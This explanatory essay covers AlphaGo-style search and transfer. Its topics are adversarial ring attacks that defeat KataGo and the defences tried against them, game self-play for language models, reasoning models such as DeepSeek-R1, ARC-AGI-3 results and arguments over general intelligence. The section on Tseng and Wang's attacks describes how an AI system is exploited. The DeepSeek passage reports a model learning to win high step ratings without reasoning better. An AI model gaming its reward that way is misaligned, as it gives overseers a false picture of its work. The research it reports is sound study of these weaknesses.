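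A month later Ke Jie, who had lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to play badly, even when giving them nine handicap stones (三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026)). His remarks are weak evidence about current programs because he didn't identify particular games, but the handicap matches the one Wang and colleagues' expert gave.

### Why more search doesn't solve the problem

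A group of stones in Go is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, which means it won't protect the group.

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu explains that this rule of thumb can fail when a group forms a loop. Stones that look as if the opponent could cut them off may be connected around the other side of the loop. Beginners make this mistake too, but usually understand the exception once someone explains it. Wu thinks networks apply what they learned about ordinary groups to loops, which are very rare in their training games.

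Self-play probably contributes to this. A program that plays only against copies of itself seldom faces play aimed at creating rings, so its training includes few games that could expose its errors in judging them.

Search can correct a wrong evaluation when it reaches a position where the mistake is obvious. The superko trick takes only a few moves, and Tseng and colleagues found that it worked less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more. Capturing a large ring can take far longer, so a search may stop at many positions where the ring still looks safe.

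The policy network can also cause the search to miss the danger. In the earlier example of AlphaGo's selection rule, lowering an untried move's prior from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would mean the search first tries it after 360,000 visits instead of 3,600. Even then, a single try may change little, because the value network may rate the resulting position as harmless. The search then returns to its preferred move.

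More lookahead therefore makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't correct the mistaken judgement it relies on. The attacker doesn't need deep lookahead. It did best with 128 to 600 simulations per move, and Wang and colleagues found that more simulations didn't help and may have made it worse.

### Can KataGo learn to defend itself?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version that ran 32 simulations per move won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against this version when this version ran 4,096 simulations per move.

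Tseng and colleagues tested this defence again on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. They then trained new ring attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by a new attacker |
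|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The later version of KataGo did worse at the same amount of search, but it faced a different attacker, so the two figures don't show that practice made it weaker.

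The defences did help against familiar attacks. After the nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker in the series, and its final opponent needed about a quarter of the defender's training computation. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 simulations but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. The defender's training therefore made some attacks fail against a deeper search but did not remove the weakness.

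The transformer result also rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause, but a network that combines the two designs may do better than either. Ju and colleagues tested one on 24 games from the original attack. What they call the attack probability was 24 percent, compared with 70 percent for a purely convolutional network, and the combined network recognised ladders correctly 80 percent of the time instead of 59 percent. They did not train a new attacker against it, which is how the earlier defences were defeated.

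Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, in the number of eyes and in the groups they are fighting, and there are too many combinations for anyone to supply examples of them all.

KataGo adopted transformer networks in 2026, and these misread fewer complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. They may also handle rings better, but the attack on Tseng and colleagues' transformer succeeded, which is a good reason not to assume so.

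### Can games teach a language model mathematics?

Language models start with much broader knowledge than a Go network because they have learned from text about many subjects, including mathematics. They can also write out their reasoning before choosing a move.

*SPIRAL* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B-Base, a fairly small language model, played simple games against continually updated copies of itself. The games were noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker). Practice at Kuhn poker alone raised the model's scores on tests of mathematics and of general reasoning by more than 8 percent each. The model improved less when the researchers instead trained it to imitate 25,000 examples of expert play, so imitating good play doesn't seem to explain the whole gain.

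Kuhn poker shows what might carry over. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a jack, queen or king. Suppose you hold the queen and your opponent bets another chip. You can fold, or you can call by adding a chip of your own. If your opponent has the jack, calling gains you the three chips already in the pot. If your opponent has the king, you lose the chip you add. If p is the chance that your opponent has the jack, the expected gain from calling is

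**3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1**

so you should call if p is above 25 percent. A player who works this out considers the cases separately and weighs each by its probability, which is also how a student would solve many problems in a mathematics test. *SPIRAL* identifies this sort of calculation, along with case-by-case analysis and breaking problems into parts, as habits that the model also used in mathematics.

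*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. The model practiced two games. One was a version of Snake with two competing snakes. In the other, the model saw two views of an object and had to say how far the object had turned. This practice raised the model's average score on visual mathematics tests by about three percentage points, although the games contained no mathematics problems.

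### Lookahead or tidier reasoning?

Better lookahead is probably not the main cause of these gains. A hand of Kuhn poker lasts at most three actions, so there is very little to look ahead to. The rotation game requires no lookahead, because each round ends after the model gives one answer, yet practice on it also helped with mathematics.

A simpler explanation is that practice made the models better at using abilities they already had. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to continue text, without the later training that turns such a model into a dependable assistant. It could lose marks by stopping too early, skipping a case or failing to state a final answer. A game that rewards careful reasoning could correct these habits without teaching the model any new mathematics.

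The same researchers also used self-play to train a stronger model that had already learned to reason at length, and it improved by only about 2 percent on average. This fits this explanation, because a model that already has good reasoning habits gains less from training that teaches them. However, a stronger model also has less room to improve on the same tests.

A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same game positions for the same amount of time. One copy would have to choose moves that help several turns later, while the other would answer questions about the current position. If both improved equally at mathematics, lookahead would not be the cause of the improvement. Researchers would also need to compare answers of similar length, because a model may do better just by writing more.

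### Does chess make children better at school?

Psychologists who study chess lessons have faced a similar problem. Chess players are more intelligent on average than other people, but this may be because intelligent people are more likely to take up chess. To find out whether learning chess raises intelligence, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with children who weren't taught.

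Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of 24 such studies, with 2,788 pupils who learned chess and 2,433 who did not, as *Your move* reports. They measured the effect as g, the difference between the groups' average results in standard deviations. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* gives their main figures:

| What the tests measured | Effect of chess lessons (g) |
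|---|---|
| All academic and cognitive skills | 0.34 |
| Mathematics | 0.38 |
| Literacy | 0.25 |

An effect of 0.34 would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63 percent of the comparison group. But most of the studies compared chess with ordinary schooling. Children may do better because they enjoy a new activity, get an enthusiastic teacher or know that someone expects them to improve. To rule out these explanations, a study needs an active control group, which takes up a different new activity.

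Sala and Gobet ran two experiments on whether learning chess improves pupils' mathematics. In the first, with 233 pupils, one group learned chess for 25 hours, another played draughts and a third had its usual lessons. The groups showed no significant difference in mathematical problem-solving afterwards. The second experiment, with 52 pupils, used Go instead of draughts, and again the groups did not differ significantly. It was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but neither experiment supports the idea that chess has a special effect on mathematics.

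In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet combined studies of chess, music and working-memory training, which exercises the ability to hold information in mind. All three showed small to moderate effects overall, but the effects were smaller in better-designed studies. From this, they concluded that skills rarely carry over to distant subjects. Working memory is one of the general abilities behind planning, because a person who thinks several moves ahead has to keep the imagined positions in mind. Training it does not seem to improve schoolwork much.

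Chess may be more useful when the lesson connects it to mathematics. *Your move* examined Danish primary schools that replaced one mathematics lesson a week with a mathematics lesson based on chess, and found mostly positive effects on test scores. When children use the board to practise coordinates or compare diagonals with rows, for example, some of what they learn is already mathematics. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* concludes that gains in mathematics appear in the short term but not in the long term.

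### What decides whether skill carries over?

Whether skill carries over depends most obviously on how much content the two tasks share. Much of what a network learns on a 19-by-19 Go board is also true on a smaller one, and a chess lesson about coordinates teaches something that may appear on a mathematics test. Chess and Go share much less, although looking ahead helps in both.

Content shared by two tasks helps a learner only if it represents that content in a form it can use in the new task. In Go, the same capture rules apply to ordinary groups of stones and to groups that form a ring, but KataGo's network seems to have learned shortcuts that work only for ordinary groups. A language model can describe a poker hand and a probability problem in the same words, so it can use a habit strengthened by one when working on the other. AlphaZero's chess network has no common language of this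 kind for chess and Go.

Broad earlier learning makes it easier to find a useful representation. A person who hears that a ring of stones can die already understands circles, connections and exceptions to rules, and can apply the warning to rings of any shape. KataGo needed many examples and still missed some variations. The language models had also learned a great deal beforehand, so their improvement after training on a simple game is weak evidence that the game taught them to reason.

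AlphaGo's search procedure is easier to transfer to other tasks than its learned evaluations are. But MuZero's results in unfamiliar mazes showed that search can't make up for a value function that doesn't work in the new situation.

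## Does extended reasoning in language models work like AlphaGo's search?

Since 2024, AI companies have trained language models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Like AlphaGo, these models often make better decisions with more computation, but they use it very differently.

### How a model learns to reason in writing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A **reasoning model** is a language model trained to write out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Because the network reads everything written so far, it can build on earlier steps to reach a result that it couldn't reach in a single pass.

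The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a model that had only learned to continue text, and used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or a coding task with tests.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts.
3. The program rewards correct answers, and also rewards the model for keeping its working separate from its answer.
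4. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on

**(reward − average reward) / standard deviation**

calculated over the 16 attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its weight is 3.87. If all 16 are correct, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

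Nobody showed this first version of the model how to reason. During training, its written reasoning became much longer, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It also began to check its results and try other approaches. In one attempt, it wrote "Wait, wait" after several lines of algebra and went back to the original equation.

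### What plays the role of each part?

| | AlphaGo | A reasoning model such as R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A network that rates possible moves | The language model, which rates possible next tokens |
| Value function | A network that estimates who is winning | No separate part, though the model can write that an approach looks wrong |
| Model | The rules of Go | Whatever the language model has learned about consequences |
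| Tree | Stored positions with visit counts and averages | One continuous text, which can return to an earlier step |
| Final score | The rules, both in training and during a search | An answer checker in training, and usually nothing afterwards |

The biggest difference is that AlphaGo keeps a tree of alternatives, so it can compare them and return to the most promising one. A reasoning model can write "let's try another approach", but no part of the program makes it do so or records how each approach turned out, so it can follow a wrong idea to the end. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model, R1, solved 79.8 percent of AIME problems per attempt, but solved 90 percent at least once in 64 attempts.

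R1's training also resembles the early self-play stage of the original AlphaGo more than it resembles AlphaGo Zero's training. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the search how promising each move was. R1 receives one result for a whole attempt, so a correct answer also reinforces any mistakes it made along the way.

Unlike AlphaZero, a reasoning model can vary the size of its steps. It can write "suppose the number is even" and deal with infinitely many cases at once, or plan a journey first by city and then by street.

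### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo more closely. Its researchers had the model divide its answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to look for good sequences of steps, and trained the model and a value function on the answers they found. *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives two main reasons for the failure.

One obstacle to search was the number of possible continuations. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of recent competition problems. Even with only two sensible choices for each token, there would be about 10²⁶⁴⁷ possible texts of that length, compared with roughly 10⁴⁸⁰ possible Go games of 200 moves. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but it could then get stuck on the best of a poor selection.

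The value function was the other obstacle. AlphaGo could learn from millions of finished Go games, each with a clear winner. It is much harder to tell whether half a solution to a mathematics problem is promising. DeepSeek had similar trouble with a related method that rates each step of the working. It was hard to define a step and to tell whether it was correct, and the model learned to get high ratings without reasoning better.

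Tree search could still improve answers if the researchers gave it an already trained value function, but they couldn't reproduce AlphaGo Zero's cycle, in which the search and the network improve each other. This failure matters because Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero benefited most from search while it was learning.

DeepSeek's researchers cautioned that their failure didn't prove the approach unworkable. Later that year, *DeepSearch* (2025) reported success in using tree search to train a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95 percent on mathematics tests, a record for its size, and its training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. Tree search also works in AlphaProof, where a computer can check every step.

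### Can a language model search a game tree?

Board games avoid both of DeepSeek's problems, because they have a limited number of moves and good programs for rating positions. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used board games to test two ways of adding search to a language model. Their model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex from games written as text. It can predict the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each one, so it serves as the game model, the policy and the value function.

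In **external search**, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the language model at each new position. For chess, it doesn't need the rules, because the language model predicts them almost perfectly. These are the chess ratings from one tournament:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1367 |
| With 100 simulations per move | 1435 |
| With 500 simulations | 1592 |
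| With 2,000 simulations | 1707 |
| Stockfish at its strongest setting | 1990 |

These ratings apply only within the tournament. With 2,000 simulations, the program would score about 88 percent against the language model alone.

In **internal search**, the model writes out the search tree itself. Schultz and colleagues trained it on examples that list several moves, the resulting positions and the best replies, and then work back to a choice. In one position, the model's first estimate favoured a move to d6. After writing out its three best moves and looking one step further along each, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It played better when it wrote larger trees, although the researchers tested only trees up to two levels deep and four moves wide.

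Written reasoning can therefore be a genuine tree search if the training data contains such searches. But the training depended heavily on an outside chess engine, Stockfish, to rate the positions from which the model learned. R1 had no comparable source of ratings for steps in a mathematical argument. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design a good value function for general conversation remains an open question.

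### Noam Brown's case for thinking longer

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, draws a more general lesson from game programs in his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026). His first example is poker, where developers competed for years by building larger programs. In 2015, his team's program lost clearly to four professionals over 80,000 hands. The team then found that planning during play made an enormous difference, and its next program beat top players in 2017. AlphaGo Zero also needed search to become superhuman.

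Language models had no general way to spend more computation on an answer. In an interview with Imbue, before reasoning models appeared, Brown pointed out that developers were making the models larger while the computation spent on each answer stayed fixed. Written reasoning removed that limit. Brown reports that o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, while a later model, which reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, worked for hours.

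In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown compares the development of language models with AlphaGo's. Both first learned from human data, AlphaGo from games and language models from text, and then improved by using more computation for each decision. AlphaGo's last step was self-play, which Brown doubts language models can simply copy. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Mathematics has no opponent, so the same training could produce strange behaviour.

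Brown's argument is strong evidence that more computation when making a decision helps in many areas, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaGo's search carries over, because poker programs, Go programs and reasoning models use that computation in quite different ways.

Thinking for longer also needs good judgement to be useful. Brown told Latent Space that a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess if it thought for a thousand years. Similarly, when DeepSeek tried its training method on two smaller models, the models wrote longer but more repetitive answers, and their mathematics didn't improve meaningfully.

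### Does thinking longer help with easy questions?

Brown also gives an example where thinking is almost useless. A person who doesn't know someone's date of birth can guess the decade but can't work out the day. Thinking still helps in noughts and crosses. Brown says GPT-4.5 played it reasonably well without written reasoning but sometimes made mistakes.

DeepSeek's results show a similar division. The company built an ordinary assistant, V3, and the reasoning model R1 from the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives their scores on many tests, including these:

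| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Short factual questions in English | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 68.0% | 63.7% |
| Following explicit instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

R1 improved most on problems that take several steps to solve. It improved little or did worse on the rest, though other differences in training may explain some of the smaller changes.

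A fairer test varies how long the same model reasons. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer, but became less accurate on some tasks built to find out when longer reasoning does harm. This seems to be a different problem from the one that makes larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, because longer reasoning had little effect on several of those tasks.

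Longer thinking can also hurt when a model hasn't learned to use it. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound became much less accurate when it reasoned for longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its results erratic. After the researchers also rewarded good reasoning and penalised overthinking, the model reached its best accuracy, 77.1 percent, with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. R1 used more than 200 times as many tokens on competition mathematics.

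Suppose that when a model reviews its answers, it corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones but changes 4 percent of the right ones to wrong ones. Reviewing can then help with hard questions and hurt with easy ones, where the model has fewer wrong answers to correct.

- On hard questions, where its first answer is right 30 percent of the time, the review raises accuracy to 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 57 percent.
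- On easy questions, where its first answer is right 95 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 93 percent.

With these rates, the review helps only if the first answer is right less than about 91 percent of the time. A model that could detect when its first answer was likely to be right would avoid most of the harm.

R1 learned to some extent to match the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question, without a set target length for each one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports fewer than 100 tokens for questions like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the easier competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. AlphaGo can also spend more time on difficult positions, but none of its problems are as easy as 1 + 1.

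### Games without instructions

If reasoning models have a general ability to think things through, they should handle problems that are new to them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with 135 simple video games, most of which the foundation keeps private. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but receives no instructions and isn't told the goal.

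A player therefore has to experiment to learn what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and creatures with goals. They also aimed for random play to beat a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the easy opening levels. By contrast, in many of the Atari games that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the results of random play were enough to identify the best action.

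Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all.

The score for each level is

**(actions a good human player needed / actions the AI needed)²**

with a limit on the credit for beating the human. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25 percent. The official test stops the AI at five times the human figure, when it could earn only 4 percent. A preview version had been much more lenient. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that its time limits allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, enough for a program to try a very large number of possibilities.

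Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes, so the scoring favours a player who works out what a move will do over one who tries the move to find out.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

When the test launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. By November, the leading models had almost mastered it, but their scores depended heavily on the software that connected them to the games.

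| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted scores for November come from ARC Prize's results page. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard score for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

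In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The rest of its reasoning disappears after each action, as The Decoder explains. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in the adapted setup. No leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup.

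AlphaGo could rebuild its search tree from scratch after every move because it always has the rules of Go. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to discover the rules, so a model that loses its reasoning may also lose what it has learned about the game.

OpenAI designed these memory features for general use, unlike software that people write for particular games, which may carry over poorly to others. In *ARC-AGI-3*, one custom program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on another game the model scored 0 percent with or without the program.

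### How much of the improvement came from thinking longer?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares both setups at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
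| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra usually scored much higher with more reasoning, although it scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. In the adapted setup, it did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum. The adapted scores had little room to rise, but even the lowest was far above the best standard score. For this model, retaining what it had already worked out mattered more than reasoning longer about the next move.

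Maximum reasoning was also the cheapest setting in both setups. This is probably because a model that reasons more about each move makes fewer unnecessary moves, which can reduce the computation needed for the whole task.

GPT-6 Astra planned several steps ahead. ARC Prize found that it recorded each game's rules in its own shorthand, along with sequences of moves it planned to make. At the maximum setting in the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

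When the researchers let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it also built its own search programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is explicit search, so it is much closer to AlphaGo than ordinary written reasoning. MuZero also searched with learned models, but it used far more practice to learn them. GPT-6 Astra could learn the rules from a short period of play because it already had broad knowledge from other areas.

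### What the scores leave uncertain

Some of the early failures may have had little to do with planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the official test, completed every level of all five. This suggests it had trouble with the visual and spatial side of the original games. But the rewritten games weren't exact copies, the public games are easier than the private ones, and completing a level is easier than completing it efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that seeing the grid wasn't the main obstacle, because the right custom software let models solve some games from the same images.

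Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. It keeps most of the new games private and made them different from the public ones. This rules out simple memorisation, but companies could still have trained their models on games of the same general kind.

A system specialised for the competition scored close to the standard scores of much larger general-purpose models, although the two were tested on different private games. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a prize in the summer to the team Tufa Labs, whose small open model played by writing and running Python code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56 percent.

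The games also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Their rules don't change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing happens while the model is thinking. GPT-6 Astra had no such advantage in the simulated kitchen, where it charred the egg. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

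## What does this say about narrow and general intelligence?

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the age of AGI had begun. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped introduce the term, disagreed. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and Legg thought Astra fell short of that, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

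People had a similar argument about AlphaGo ten years earlier. They agreed on what the program had done but disagreed about what that showed, largely because they had different ideas of what makes intelligence general.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that programs like AlphaGo have skill without general intelligence. Chollet, who created the first ARC test, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a range of tasks. Skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense, because developers can increase that skill by building in more knowledge or adding more training data.

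A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action. When it met a new situation, it would look up the most similar one and copy the action. With enough data it could play very well, but it would be useless for anything else.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it and could have used them to learn something else. A program may have become skilled by a shortcut that doesn't require those abilities. As Chollet puts it, "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

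AlphaGo Zero does badly by this measure. It trained on 4.9 million games, about 45 times as many as a person would play at ten a day for 30 years, and learned only Go from them.

A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every continuation can adapt to a new rule without any practice, which a table of stored moves can't. Chollet says, however, that such a program doesn't generalise, because nothing in the game is uncertain. AlphaGo has little of the search program's ability to adapt, because its value network would still evaluate positions by the old rules.

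Others object to the definition itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all we mean by the word. A doctor with 40 years' experience may learn more slowly than a student and still handle a much wider range of cases.

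The methods behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero now have uses outside board games. MuZero compresses YouTube videos, and AlphaTensor finds ways to multiply matrices. Chollet's statement that he knew of no such uses is therefore out of date. But engineers had to redesign the problem and train a new system each time, so these successes are better evidence of what the method and the engineers can do than of what any trained program can do.

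### How much did DeepMind build in?

DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the abilities of any person or machine as

**cognition = f(a, r, k, e)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is its built-in algorithms.
- r is the built-in ways it represents things.
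- k is its built-in knowledge.
- e is its experience.

In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to it. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three. Marcus lists several things that DeepMind's programmers supplied, and later programs show which of them were essential:

| Built into AlphaGo Zero | What happened later |
|---|---|
| The symmetry of the Go board | AlphaZero did without it and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
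| The rules, for use in the search | MuZero searched with a learned model and slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go |
| Convolution | KataGo adopted transformer networks in 2026 |
| Tree search | MuZero and KataGo still have it |

Marcus expected a system that could handle both Atari and board games to need more built-in machinery than DeepMind's programs for either. MuZero handled both less than two years later. It did have an extra network for predicting the results of its actions, but it learned to make those predictions rather than being programmed with them. Marcus therefore seems to have overestimated how much game-specific knowledge the method needed.

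Marcus's argument about tree search is better supported. A network can learn some lookahead without a built-in tree search, as the Sokoban network did, and Marcus thinks that people probably learn to search game trees too. But the best Go programs still rely on a search procedure that people wrote.

Marcus also concluded more generally that if a small set of built-in parts is enough for one kind of problem, it will probably work on similar problems, but less well as they become less similar. AlphaZero's success was good evidence about two-player games with no chance or hidden information, but much weaker evidence about games like Diplomacy, in which players have to form alliances.

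### What did AlphaGo Zero's speed suggest?

The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, warned that AlphaGo's earlier victory over Fan Hui did not by itself demonstrate progress towards general AI. People first had to allow for the hardware, data and effort behind it. The largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, and 15 to 20 people had worked on the program. More hardware alone raised its rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, and a lead of 800 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 99 percent. Brundage would have considered the result more significant if DeepMind had used its existing Atari program to reach the same level at Go.

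Brundage also said in advance that people should consider the techniques more general if a program could reach this level through self-play alone, or if similar networks became superhuman at other games. DeepMind had done both by the end of 2017.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky related AlphaGo Zero to his earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected AI to depend on a great deal of specialised knowledge and on components from many companies.

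In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and was both simpler and stronger than the previous version. A single laboratory built it. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.

Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". He argued that if AI progress had to be slow and depend on many suppliers, even a narrow program should not have advanced as AlphaGo did. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and replied that people had the same system and took centuries to learn to play it.

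Hanson replied that computer science had produced simple, powerful tools before. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions in many fields. Yet programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and all of them together had not come close to general AI. Hanson therefore saw one more tool as little evidence that a few simple ones would be enough for the whole economy. He thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

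Language models have since provided some of that evidence, and it mostly favours Yudkowsky. In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that systems like GPT-3 were simpler in architecture and generalised more than even he had claimed when arguing against Hanson. But the best results often depend on additional parts. In the RoboDojo tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra did far better when it worked with a specialised robot policy and studied demonstrations first.

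The evidence gives less support to the idea that one team could leave everyone else behind. A commenter on Yudkowsky's argument suggested that large jumps are more likely in a field like Go, which was not a competitive industry. Progress in general-purpose AI can also be sudden. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose greatly between March and September 2026, but a rival company had beaten that score by November.

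### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed whether an AI could become brilliant at mathematics without becoming good at much else. They used "deep" in a different sense from planning depth. Yudkowsky calls a way of solving problems deep if it is abstract and works in many subjects, and shallow if it is a memorised pattern that fails on examples slightly different from those it was learned from.

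Yudkowsky compared this to driving. A system that learns to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, even if nobody wanted that, because the two tasks have much in common. He thought mathematics was closer to other kinds of problem-solving than it looks. When people prove theorems, they reuse abilities that their ancestors needed to make stone axes and deal with other people.

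Ngo thought Yudkowsky might be overestimating the connection. He said that people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted that this can happen. For example, someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see can also hear.

Ngo also imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that period and be excellent at planning the next experiment, but lose track of what it was doing after a week and fail at a long task, because nothing in its training had required a longer memory.

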